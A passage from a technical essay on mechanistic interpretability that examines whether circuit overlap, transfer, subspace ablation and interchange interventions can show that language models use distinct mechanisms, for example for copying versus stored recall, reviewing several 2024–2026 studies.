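where $m(x_A)$ is the intact model's score on the normal prompt, $m(\tilde{x}_A)$ is its score on the corrupted one, and $m_B(x_A)$ is the score with only B's edges working normally. Even a task's own circuit rarely reaches 1, so the paper also divides $F(A,B)$ by $F(A,A)$. Suppose the model scores 4 on copying and 0 on corrupted prompts, the copying circuit scores 3.6, and the table circuit scores 0.4. The table circuit then recovers 0.1/0.9, or 11%, of what the copying circuit does.

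Overlap depends heavily on the unit of analysis, so two tasks with identical circuits at one level can appear to share almost nothing at another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. With one search method, circuits made of whole components overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 in the Gemma-2 models, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. Circuits made of single neurons overlapped by at most 0.19 in any model, apart from one pair of closely related tasks.

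Circuits with higher overlap can also transfer worse to other tasks. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a sequence overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, while most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. Yet these three circuits did worse than most on other tasks.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested circuits on each other's tasks, assuming that circuits with the same mechanism should be able to replace each other. The paper also notes that finding out whether overlap predicts this kind of transfer requires some pairs of circuits that do transfer. One way to get such pairs is to keep the task fixed and change something that shouldn't matter.

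### One task, 75 circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so the task doesn't obviously require a separate mechanism for each.

The researchers counted how often each word occurs in the training text of the Pythia models. They formed four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for word length, and a control condition that sampled words according to their frequency. They drew three independent sets of prompts for each of these five conditions. Across five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

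Their search method, ACDC, starts with every connection in the model and tests each in turn by replacing its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Removing a circuit from the model reduced accuracy to below 0.5% in all 75 cases.

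| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94.4% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0% |

In every model, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. The circuits also showed other signs of specialisation. Circuits for rare words were larger in the four larger models, and they handled common words better than circuits for common words handled rare ones. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. A researcher could easily have reported these results as evidence of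 separate copying circuits for rare and common words.

The same-band column shows that low overlap is not enough to conclude that two circuits do different things. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385, so nearly all of the difference between bands also appears within a single band. Only 21% to 27% of the edges in that model appeared in all three extractions from a band. But a circuit from one set of prompts worked just as well on another set from the same band, with an average accuracy between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original, depending on the model.

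The researchers attribute this variation to redundancy. A greedy search such as ACDC keeps only one of two redundant routes, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps, even though the model is the same. Consistent with this explanation, most of the edges found in only one condition scored near or below the cutoff for inclusion on a separate measure of importance.

### Do the extra edges serve only one band?

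To find out whether the differences between circuits mattered, the researchers first identified a universal core, the edges found in all five conditions. They then added the extra edges from one band and measured how much accuracy rose on each band. Let $\Delta_b$ be the rise on the band $b$ that the edges came from, $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ the rise on another band $b'$, and $n$ the number of conditions. Transfer efficiency is

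$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b' \neq b}\Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}.$$

Transfer efficiency is 100% if the extra edges raise accuracy equally on every band and 0% if they raise it only on their own. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010. Across the five models, transfer efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%.

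It is not entirely clear which edges the researchers added. The paper defines them as edges found in only one condition, but they seem to include everything outside the core, even edges that several bands share. In all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the core and a full circuit, to two decimal places. Yet the paper reports that edges from only one condition add almost nothing once the circuit includes those found in at least three. If the added edges do include shared ones, the results show that whole circuits work across bands, but they are weaker evidence about edges that appear in a single band. Those single-band edges scored 0% on their own, and only about 1% of them reappeared in all three extractions, so most are probably noise.

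The clearest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from adding edges that were found in most, but not all, of the five conditions. The universal core, which contains only the edges found in all five, kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. The universal core had therefore missed shared edges because each search kept a slightly different selection of them. In the largest model, the universal core included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

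The paper calls it "phantom specialization" when circuits look specialised but tests find no reliable difference in what they compute. Before accepting specialisation as genuine, the researchers would want to see that circuits transfer poorly between conditions, that removing the parts specific to one condition harms performance on that condition in particular, and that the internal representations differ in a way that traces back to separate causal pathways.

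They tested the representations with interchange interventions, replacing the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band and checking whether the model then gave that prompt's answer. At the best layer, each of the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time. Using a prompt from the same band instead changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

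This is weaker support than it seems, because in three of the five models the best layer was the last one, where a patch carries over the finished answer. The patch shows that the model represents rare and common answers in compatible ways by that point, but not that it found them in the same way.

The one clear effect of word frequency was that the models settled on rare words later (at 78% to 90% of their depth) than on common words (at 61% to 72%). The cause is unknown. Similarly, a difference in timing between copied and recalled answers would not show that different mechanisms produce them.

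The researchers repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose "is" or "are". Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% between the bands they could match for word length. Rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models, transfer was better in the opposite direction from before. The apparent advantage of rare-word circuits in the copying task therefore probably came from their size.

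### Scoring edges or whole components

These comparisons use what the paper calls edge-level scoring, which counts only the connections (edges) that the search selected. Many circuit studies instead use source-level scoring. If the search selected at least one of a component's outgoing edges, source-level scoring lets all of them carry normal signals, including those the search deleted.

The universal core's accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 with edge-level scoring and from 0.51 to 0.99 with source-level scoring. Source-level scoring raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, so it could make a small, incomplete core look like an almost perfect circuit.

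Source-level scoring could also hide a real functional split. If the table circuit includes one minor edge from a copying head to a late MLP block, source-level scoring also restores the head's direct connection to the output. The table circuit may then copy well, but the high transfer would come from a connection outside the circuit.

### A small advantage that depends on the ablation

The extra edges helped their own band slightly more than the others. With resample ablation, the difference in accuracy was 0.016 to 0.029 and was statistically significant in all five models. With zero ablation, it was at most 0.012 and changed sign in two models. The researchers conclude that the advantage was probably an artefact of resample ablation.

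I think this conclusion is too strong. Zero ablation left the circuits in the three larger models with almost no accuracy, so there was little room for an advantage to appear. Mean ablation preserved more performance. With it, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, but in the three largest it was about 0.05 to 0.07, larger than with resample ablation. Transfer efficiency in the largest model fell to 66%. The paper itself warns, when discussing subject–verb agreement, that a significant result under one ablation and a non-significant one under another do not show that the two disagree. Most of what these circuits do is shared across bands, but a small specialised contribution remains possible.

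The method would also miss some kinds of specialisation. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so two bands could use an edge at different positions and still seem to share it. In the copy-or-table task, a head might carry the 7 from the pair K 7 under one cue and information about the cue under the other, using the same edge to the output. The study also did not look for differences between features inside a component. Within these limits, the method can detect a real difference, since it found very little transfer between copying and a memorised table in small transformers trained to do both.

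### Nearly separate circuits for one task

The frequency-band study compared circuits that happened to differ, whereas *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately looked for different ones. It searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could identify indirect objects with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both chose the right name every time. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

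Even without the penalty, twenty searches from different random starting points gave very different circuits. The circuits averaged 987 edges, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

The researchers argue that such circuits are all active in the model's normal operation and are not merely backups, but their own removal test makes this less certain. When the model ran on only the edges outside the first circuit, which include 93% of the second, its accuracy was just 46%. The second circuit can do the task when the rest of the model is switched off, but most of it cannot do so when the other edges outside the first circuit are also active. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both circuits, or the other connections may interfere. In either case, this is not good evidence for two independent routes working in parallel.

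The low overlap also depends on how much of the model's behaviour the circuit has to reproduce. In these tests, the circuit only had to score the right name above one other name. With a different search method that also optimised only for the right answer, the lowest overlap between repeated circuits was 0.064. When that method had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 0.34. A comparison of memory circuits should therefore use the same target for both functions, preferably a demanding one.

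The researchers found a circuit of three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. When they excluded those edges, their search could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task. But when they split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names, it found good circuits without those edges for each group. The three edges had seemed necessary only because the search had to find one circuit that worked for both groups.

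*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average over all the prompts for a task and return one circuit. They therefore cannot reveal that different prompts use different mechanisms, as would happen if heads swapped roles between queries.

### Different neurons, same change of answer

Circuits for recalling stored facts are similarly non-unique. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied questions that require two facts, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model first has to identify the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question, which in this example asks who the main character is. Models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters then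 preferred answers like "Simba" on 28 of 32 questions. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

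These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects mostly added up, so each subset may have shifted the answer far enough in the same direction on its own. When the model's preference is weak, half of their combined effect is enough. The study shows that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient, but it does not show that the model contains two complete routes to the fact.

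The neurons also had much less effect on other questions of the same type. On their own question, they reduced the model's preference by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, enough to reverse it. On the other questions, they reduced it by only 0.09 to 0.18 times its original size. Stored recall can therefore look like many different functions if each circuit comes from a single fact.

High transfer can be just as misleading. In another experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero weakened the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, and doing so had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with values from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons provided a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital. A memory circuit that transfers well might likewise contain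 only components that provide general support.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against treating different circuits as interchangeable. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the indirect object circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published methods. The settings included how the search scored edges, what replaced the removed signals, and how well a circuit had to perform. Slightly under half of the combinations produced an acceptable circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was only 4%. In about 48% of the circuits, the behaviour was mainly in early layers, and in 44% it was mainly in late layers.

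On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. The circuits had similar accuracy, but the prompts they answered correctly overlapped barely more than expected by chance.

A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were barely better than guessing, so little agreement would be expected among them. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%. Similar average accuracy is therefore not enough to call two circuits equivalent. Low kappa does not establish that their mechanisms differ, though, because two damaged versions of one mechanism could also fail on different prompts.

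In the frequency-band study, pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, and their average accuracies ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% of prompts if both had an accuracy of 0.88, and on about 92% if both had an accuracy of 0.96. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that the circuits make the same mistakes. They have similar average accuracy but may fail on different prompts.

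### The baseline for a memory claim

A claim that copying and table lookup use different circuits needs a comparison with the variation inside each function. Suppose a researcher extracts two copying circuits, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and two table circuits, $B_1$ and $B_2$, from independent sets of prompts. The relevant quantity is

$$\frac{J(A_1,A_2) + J(B_1,B_2)}{2} - \bar{J}(A,B),$$

where $\bar{J}(A,B)$ is the average overlap of the four pairs that combine a copying circuit with a table circuit. If repeated extractions overlap by 0.39 and the two functions overlap by 0.37, the difference is only 0.02, as in the frequency-band study. An overlap of 0.37 would be much more informative if repeated extractions overlapped by 0.90. More than two extractions are better, because the researcher also needs to know how much these overlaps vary.

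The circuits should have similar sizes. If a copying circuit has 100 edges and a table circuit has 25, their overlap cannot exceed 0.25, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Reporting the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one avoids this problem. Mahale notes that two random circuits of $k$ edges from a model with $N$ edges overlap by about $k/(2N-k)$, which is 0.003 for 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. Circuits can easily overlap more than this chance level, so the repeated extractions are a more demanding comparison.

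Transfer should also be measured within and between the two functions. Each copying circuit should be tested on new copying prompts and on table prompts, and each table circuit on new table prompts and on copying prompts, using edge-level scoring and the same kind of ablation in every test. High transfer within each function and low transfer between them would be much stronger evidence of a difference than low overlap alone.

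For stored recall, the repeated extractions must also use different facts. Yavuz's results suggest that a circuit for the table entry K to 3 may not work for M to 8. If the K circuit transfers as poorly to M as it does to copying, its poor transfer to copying reflects the choice of entry rather than a boundary between two kinds of memory.

Even a large drop in transfer does not rule out one of the rival hypotheses, that both tasks use a single mechanism but reach it by different routes. In that case, the same head would retrieve the answer in both circuits, but each circuit would fail at the other task because it lacks the component that prepares the other kind of answer.

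## Can two functions be distinct when they use the same components?

Suppose the copying circuit and the table circuit share a head. The head may retrieve the answer in both tasks, in which case there is only one retrieval mechanism, or it may do something unrelated in each. The lists of components are the same either way, so an experimenter has to find out what the head does in each task.

### What a shared head might be doing

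The head may do the same thing for both tasks, such as fetching a digit that came from the prompt in one run and from an earlier MLP block in another. The two functions then share an operation as well as a component. This is evidence against two separate memory functions only if the shared operation is the retrieval itself.

Two functions can also have only their location in common. A head can carry the two digits along perpendicular directions of its output, so a later component can read one without the other. An MLP block has even more room for this, since its output is a sum over thousands of neurons and different neurons can serve different tasks.

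Finally, the head may switch jobs from one prompt to another. If these are really different operations, the functions again share only a location.

| What the head does | Effect of removing the head | Effect of changing one direction of its output | What the functions share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches either digit in the same way | Both kinds of answer fail | Both kinds of answer can change | Operation and location |
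| Carries the two digits along separate directions | Both kinds of answer fail | Only one kind changes | Location |
| Does different jobs on different prompts | Each kind fails where the head supplies it | Depends on the prompt | Location |

Removing the whole head can't distinguish the first two rows.

### Reuse across tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) provided an early example of component reuse. They studied GPT-2 medium on a task in which the prompt lists objects and their colours, such as an orange textbook and a red puzzle, and asks for the colour of one. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) reports that the circuit for this task shares many mechanisms with the circuit for indirect object identification. This is plausible, since both tasks require the model to pick one item from several in the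 prompt.

Hanna and colleagues found similar reuse in five newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They added a third task, entity tracking, in which the prompt says which object is in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them. The circuits for the three tasks overlapped by 0.27 on average, compared with a median of 0.11 across all task pairs in the study. But the three tasks no longer formed a clear group when the researchers measured how well each circuit could do the others' tasks.

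Circuits also share some parts that are too general to show that two tasks are related. Every circuit included every MLP block, and almost all the edges common to all the circuits ran between MLP blocks. These edges spanned the full depth of the models, so they can't all belong to the early processing of words. When the researchers excluded these edges, each circuit shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

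This complicates research on memory, because MLP blocks are where researchers usually look for stored knowledge. If the block that holds the table also appears in the copying circuit, the overlap may only mean that every task needs that block for something.

### Grammar and the use of language

The study mainly set out to test an idea from neuroscience. Some researchers argue that the human brain has a network for language itself that is separate from the regions for reasoning and other kinds of thought. Hanna and colleagues chose five "formal" tasks about grammar, word forms and word meaning, and five "functional" tasks that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking objects.

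They extracted the circuits with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the importance of every edge without cutting them one by one. In its basic form, the estimate for the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_{v}\, m.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v\, m$ measures how sensitive the task score $m$ is to the input of $v$. EAP-IG improves on this estimate by calculating the sensitivity at several points between the two prompts. The researchers ranked the edges by the absolute value of the estimate and kept the fewest top-ranked edges needed to recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

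| Pair of tasks | Median structural overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Formal circuits overlap with one another about as little as they overlap with functional circuits, so overlap doesn't support a split between the two groups. Cross-task faithfulness is lower between the groups than within them, but it is low everywhere. A circuit that recovers 85% of its own task typically recovers only 11% to 14% of another task in the same group. Most of the loss therefore comes from changing the task, and crossing from one group to the other adds only a little more. An experimenter who compared just one formal task with one functional task might have found a score of 0.01 and wrongly attributed the whole loss to the boundary between the groups.

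The groups are easier to see when the tasks are clustered by which circuits can do them. All five formal tasks then fall into one cluster. The same happens with circuits built from whole components or single neurons, where the separation is clearer. In the edge-level analysis, the two fact-recall tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, formed their own cluster, away from entity tracking. This is weak evidence for a separate memory function, since the two tasks are nearly the same and would probably cluster together in any case.

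The functional tasks use grammar because their prompts are in English, but this does not explain the overlap between the groups. Hanna and colleagues also tested symbolic arithmetic and the repetition of random tokens, which involve no sentences, and the circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average. The researchers concluded that these models have no single region for formal language, but that formal tasks may share some mechanisms.

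### Language and arithmetic

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* reaches a stronger conclusion with the same extraction method. The researchers compared ten tasks in five models and tried to separate the ability a task needs from the form of its prompt. They posed the same sums in digits and in words, and asked the models to spell out an expression without calculating it. The main analysis kept the top 2.5% of edges for each task.

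These are the cross-task faithfulness scores for five of the tasks in one model, Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Verb agreement | Pronoun agreement | Word categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronoun agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
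| Word categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The two arithmetic circuits are almost interchangeable, so the notation matters little. They are almost useless for the linguistic tasks, but the linguistic circuits score 0.23 to 0.29 on sums in digits, which is 38% to 48% of the arithmetic circuit's own score of only 0.60. The circuit for word categories (recognising that roses are flowers, for example) does much better on sums than on verb agreement. This imbalance also appears in the two smaller Qwen3 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, though it is weaker in Gemma-2-2B.

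The imbalance may partly reflect the fixed size of the circuits. A simple task may need fewer than the allotted 2.5% of the edges, so the rest of its circuit is filled with edges that happen to help with other tasks. For instance, the circuit for spelling out an expression scored 0.48 on calculating one. When the researchers kept the smallest circuit that recovered 85% of its own task, cross-task scores fell and the separation between language and arithmetic became clearer.

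The researchers also looked for shared components where they seemed most likely, in parsing sentences and sums, which both have a structure that determines which parts belong together. They asked the models for the first term to calculate in "6 + 2 * 5" and for the head of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for the sums scored 0.14 on the sentences, and the circuit for the sentences scored 0.18 on the sums. The tasks' own circuits scored 0.57 on the sums and 0.69 on the sentences, so there was little sign of a shared parser.

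The two papers differ in how strongly they state their conclusions, largely because they compared different things. Hanna and colleagues needed five varied formal tasks to resemble one another, and they did so only slightly. The arithmetic study includes two versions of the same calculation, which makes a high score within arithmetic almost inevitable. Its linguistic tasks are more varied, and their scores on one another range from 0.07 to 0.53. The results are good evidence that the arithmetic circuits lack something the linguistic tasks need, but weaker evidence that the linguistic circuits contain nothing useful for arithmetic. The researchers warn that low overlap need not mean independence, because a few shared edges may account for much of what the circuits do.

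A comparison of copying with table lookup should therefore include several different copying tasks and several different recall tasks.

### Separate directions through the same neurons

Comparisons of heads, blocks or neurons can't reveal two functions that use different directions through the same units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions with a learned change of coordinates. If $h$ is the vector of activations, they find a matrix $Q$ such that

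$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,],$$

where $z_A$ should serve one function, $z_B$ the other, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ everything else. They compare three classes of matrix. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it can succeed only if different neurons serve different functions. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activations. An invertible matrix can stretch and skew them as well, within a limit.

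A network with two units shows why a rotation may not be enough. Let $r$ be the digit from the prompt and $s$ the digit from the table, and suppose that

$$h_1 = r + s, \qquad h_2 = s,$$

and later components recover the retrieved digit as $h_1 - h_2$ and the stored digit as $h_2$. With $r = 7$ and $s = 3$, the units are 10 and 3. Setting $h_2$ to zero removes the stored digit but also changes the retrieved digit from 7 to 10. No rotation avoids this, because the directions along which the two digits enter the vector are not perpendicular. An invertible map can use $r$ and $s$ themselves as coordinates. Setting $s$ to zero then changes the units to 7 and 0, which removes the 3 and leaves the 7 intact.

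Saha and colleagues tested their method on recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry a hidden state forward, here with 256 units. During training, a simple linear readout had to perform task A using only $z_A$, and another had to perform task B using only $z_B$. This makes each subspace sufficient for its task, but it doesn't stop $z_A$ from also containing information that task B needs. The researchers therefore ran the network on new trials and set one subspace to zero at every time step. They summarised the results in an index:

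$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) - \max(\Delta'_A, \Delta'_B),\; 0\big).$$

$\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the drops in accuracy on tasks A and B when each task's own subspace is removed, and $\Delta'_A$ and $\Delta'_B$ are the drops when the other task's subspace is removed. If the intended drops are 0.5 and 0.4 and the unintended ones are 0.1 and 0.05, the index is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The index is positive only if the smaller intended drop exceeds the larger unintended one, so a strong result on one task can't compensate for a failure on the other.

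One network learned eleven tasks, and the researchers compared two that require different computations. In one, the network responds in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in the other, it reports the stronger of two stimuli. The result depended on the network's activation function, the non-linear function each unit applies to its input.

| Activation function | Groups of units | Rotation | Invertible map |
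|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, no division of the units into two groups separated the tasks well. Even a learned search for the best division reached only 0.08. Someone studying single units would have concluded that the two tasks were thoroughly mixed, even though each task depended on its own subspace.

In another experiment, similar to the copy-or-table task, the network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue determines which one it has to report. Neither groups of units nor rotations separated the two functions. With an invertible map and 15 dimensions for each function, the index averaged 0.28 over ten networks. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%, while removing the colour subspace mainly lowered accuracy on colour.

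The researchers also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. These directions accounted for about 77% and 76% of the variation, respectively, but removing either changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. A direction can therefore carry information about a function without the network depending on that direction.

Like other flexible maps, an invertible map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Several controls make this unlikely. Random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts gave an average index of 0.0009 on the cue task, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010. The method also failed, as it should, when one task was a delayed version of the other and both needed the same comparison. The best index over all settings was then 0.05 with softplus and 0.00 with tanh. The scores from the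 eleven-task network may still be somewhat too high, because the researchers periodically measured an approximate version of the intended damage during training and kept the map that did best on it.

In language models, Saha and colleagues tested retrieval rather than ablation, although they write in their abstract that syntax and semantics dissociate under ablation. For each sentence, they generated some paraphrases and some sentences with the same grammatical structure. They trained one subspace to place paraphrases close together and another to do the same for sentences with the same structure, and then checked which sentences were nearest neighbours in each.

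The score was the advantage of the right subspace over the wrong one, as a share of the right subspace's accuracy. For the single nearest neighbour, reordering the neurons gave an advantage of 33% for syntax and 16% for semantics. Rotations raised these to 85% and 67%, and invertible maps gave 94% and 66%. So a linear map can separate much of the information about syntax from that about semantics. We don't know whether the model uses the two subspaces for different computations, because nobody removed either one while the model was running.

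If copying and table lookup used the same heads but different subspaces, an engineer could disable only one of them by removing its subspace, but not by removing heads.

### Changing one answer and leaving the other alone

Ablation shows that a function depends on a subspace, but not what the subspace holds. It might hold the retrieved digit, or only a constant signal that copying depends on. Replacing the subspace's value with one from another run is a more specific test, because the model passes only if it produces a particular new answer.

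RAVEL, a benchmark for language models, pairs this requirement with a second one. The benchmark covers attributes of an entity, such as a city's country and language. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain subspace holds the country, and replaces its value on a prompt about Paris with its value on a source prompt about Tokyo. In the cause test, the prompt asks which country the city is in, and the model should now answer "Japan". In the isolate test, the prompt asks for the city's language, and the model should still answer "French". The cause score is the share of interventions that change the target attribute to its value in the source prompt, and the isolate score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged.

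In the running example, the two attributes of a query letter are its digit in the prompt and its digit in the table. Suppose a researcher claims that a subspace of a head's output holds $R$, the retrieved digit. The prompt lists K 7 and M 2. The base run has the query K, so its answer is 7 under the copy cue and 3 under the table cue. The source run has the query M, whose retrieved digit is 2 and whose stored digit is 8. If the network runs the switch model, which does both lookups on every run, the possible results are:

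| What the subspace really holds | Answer under the copy cue | Answer under the table cue | Cause test for $R$ | Isolate test for $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ only | 2 | 3 | pass | pass |
| $R$ and $S$ | 2 | 8 | pass | fail |
| $S$ only | 7 | 8 | fail | fail |
| Neither | 7 | 3 | fail | pass |

The source has to differ from the base in both digits. If the pair K 5 were the only difference, the source's stored digit would also be 3. A subspace that held both digits would then pass the isolate test, because replacing a 3 with a 3 changes nothing.

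Averaging the two scores can hide opposite results, as the second and fourth rows show. A patch that replaces everything passes the cause test and fails the isolate test, while a patch that does nothing does the reverse, so both average 50%. Reporting the scores separately keeps this difference visible. A stricter measure is the share of base and source pairs that pass both tests.

The researcher must then repeat the experiment for $S$ with the cues' roles exchanged. If two subspaces of one head pass all four tests, the head carries two separate variables. If the head instead uses the same operation to fetch either digit and holds only the current answer, a value from a copy run will change answers under both cues, so the isolate test fails. That failure alone doesn't prove the operation is shared, because a network that runs the early-cue model also fails the isolate test for $R$.

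### One circuit from two mechanisms

A head whose function depends on the prompt creates a different problem, because most methods average over prompts before they return a circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates the problem with mixtures of tasks that are known to differ. One mixture contained equal numbers of additions, such as "10 + 50 =", and entity-binding prompts, a form of context retrieval that asks which object is in a given box. The researchers extracted circuits for each task alone and for the mixture, each containing 5% of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

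| Prompts used to extract the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit can do the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does both as well as the specialised circuits do. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore largely a combination of the other two, which suggests that the model does not use one mechanism for both tasks, even though one circuit can do both.

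Averaging an edge's importance over a mixture of prompts can hide differences between tasks. Suppose one edge has an importance of 10 on copy prompts and 0 on table prompts, a second edge has the reverse, and a third has an importance of 2 on both. In an equal mixture, the first two edges average 5 and rank above the third, although each matters on only half of the prompts. An edge that raises the score by 4 on copy prompts and lowers it by 4 on table prompts has an average importance of zero, so the search will drop it. A head that reverses its role between the two tasks could therefore disappear from the circuit.

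The paper's proposed remedy is to group the prompts before extracting any circuits. The researchers calculated the importance of every edge for each prompt and clustered prompts with similar patterns. On a mixture of indirect object identification and repeated sequences in GPT-2, this gave seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. The resulting circuits worked on their own task but hardly at all on the other. Circuits from random groups of the same prompts worked on both tasks, as expected if each had again combined two mechanisms.

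The researchers also made 136 comparisons between versions of the same task that varied in wording, length or subject matter. Each version's circuit worked on the other version in 43 comparisons, only one of the two circuits did in 86, and neither did in 7. The researchers estimated the noise in these scores by resampling the test prompts rather than extracting each circuit again, so differences between extractions may account for some of the failures.

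Clustering was less reliable here. Of the seven cases where neither circuit transferred, it gave clearly separate circuits for the two versions in four, while random grouping showed a boundary in two. In the other cases, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

The differences within entity binding matter most for a claim about memory. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit extracted from prompts that always ask about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on such prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The overlap between circuits for different positions fell steadily with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and the eighth. If every copy prompt in an experiment asked about the first pair, the copying circuit might fail on table prompts because it is specific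 to that position, which has nothing to do with stored knowledge.

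## How much does a double dissociation prove?

Saha and colleagues' index rewards a particular pattern, in which damage to one subspace impairs one task and spares another, while damage to a different subspace does the reverse. This is a double dissociation, and researchers look for the same pattern when they remove whole components. Suppose a model solves the copy-or-table task almost perfectly, and removing set A or set B costs it this much accuracy:

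| Removed | Loss under the copy cue | Loss under the table cue |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 points | 3 points |
| B | 4 points | 75 points |

Either row alone is a single dissociation, and the two together are a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage, have argued for decades about how much such a pattern proves, even though it looks like very clear evidence for separate functions.

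### Why one row is not enough

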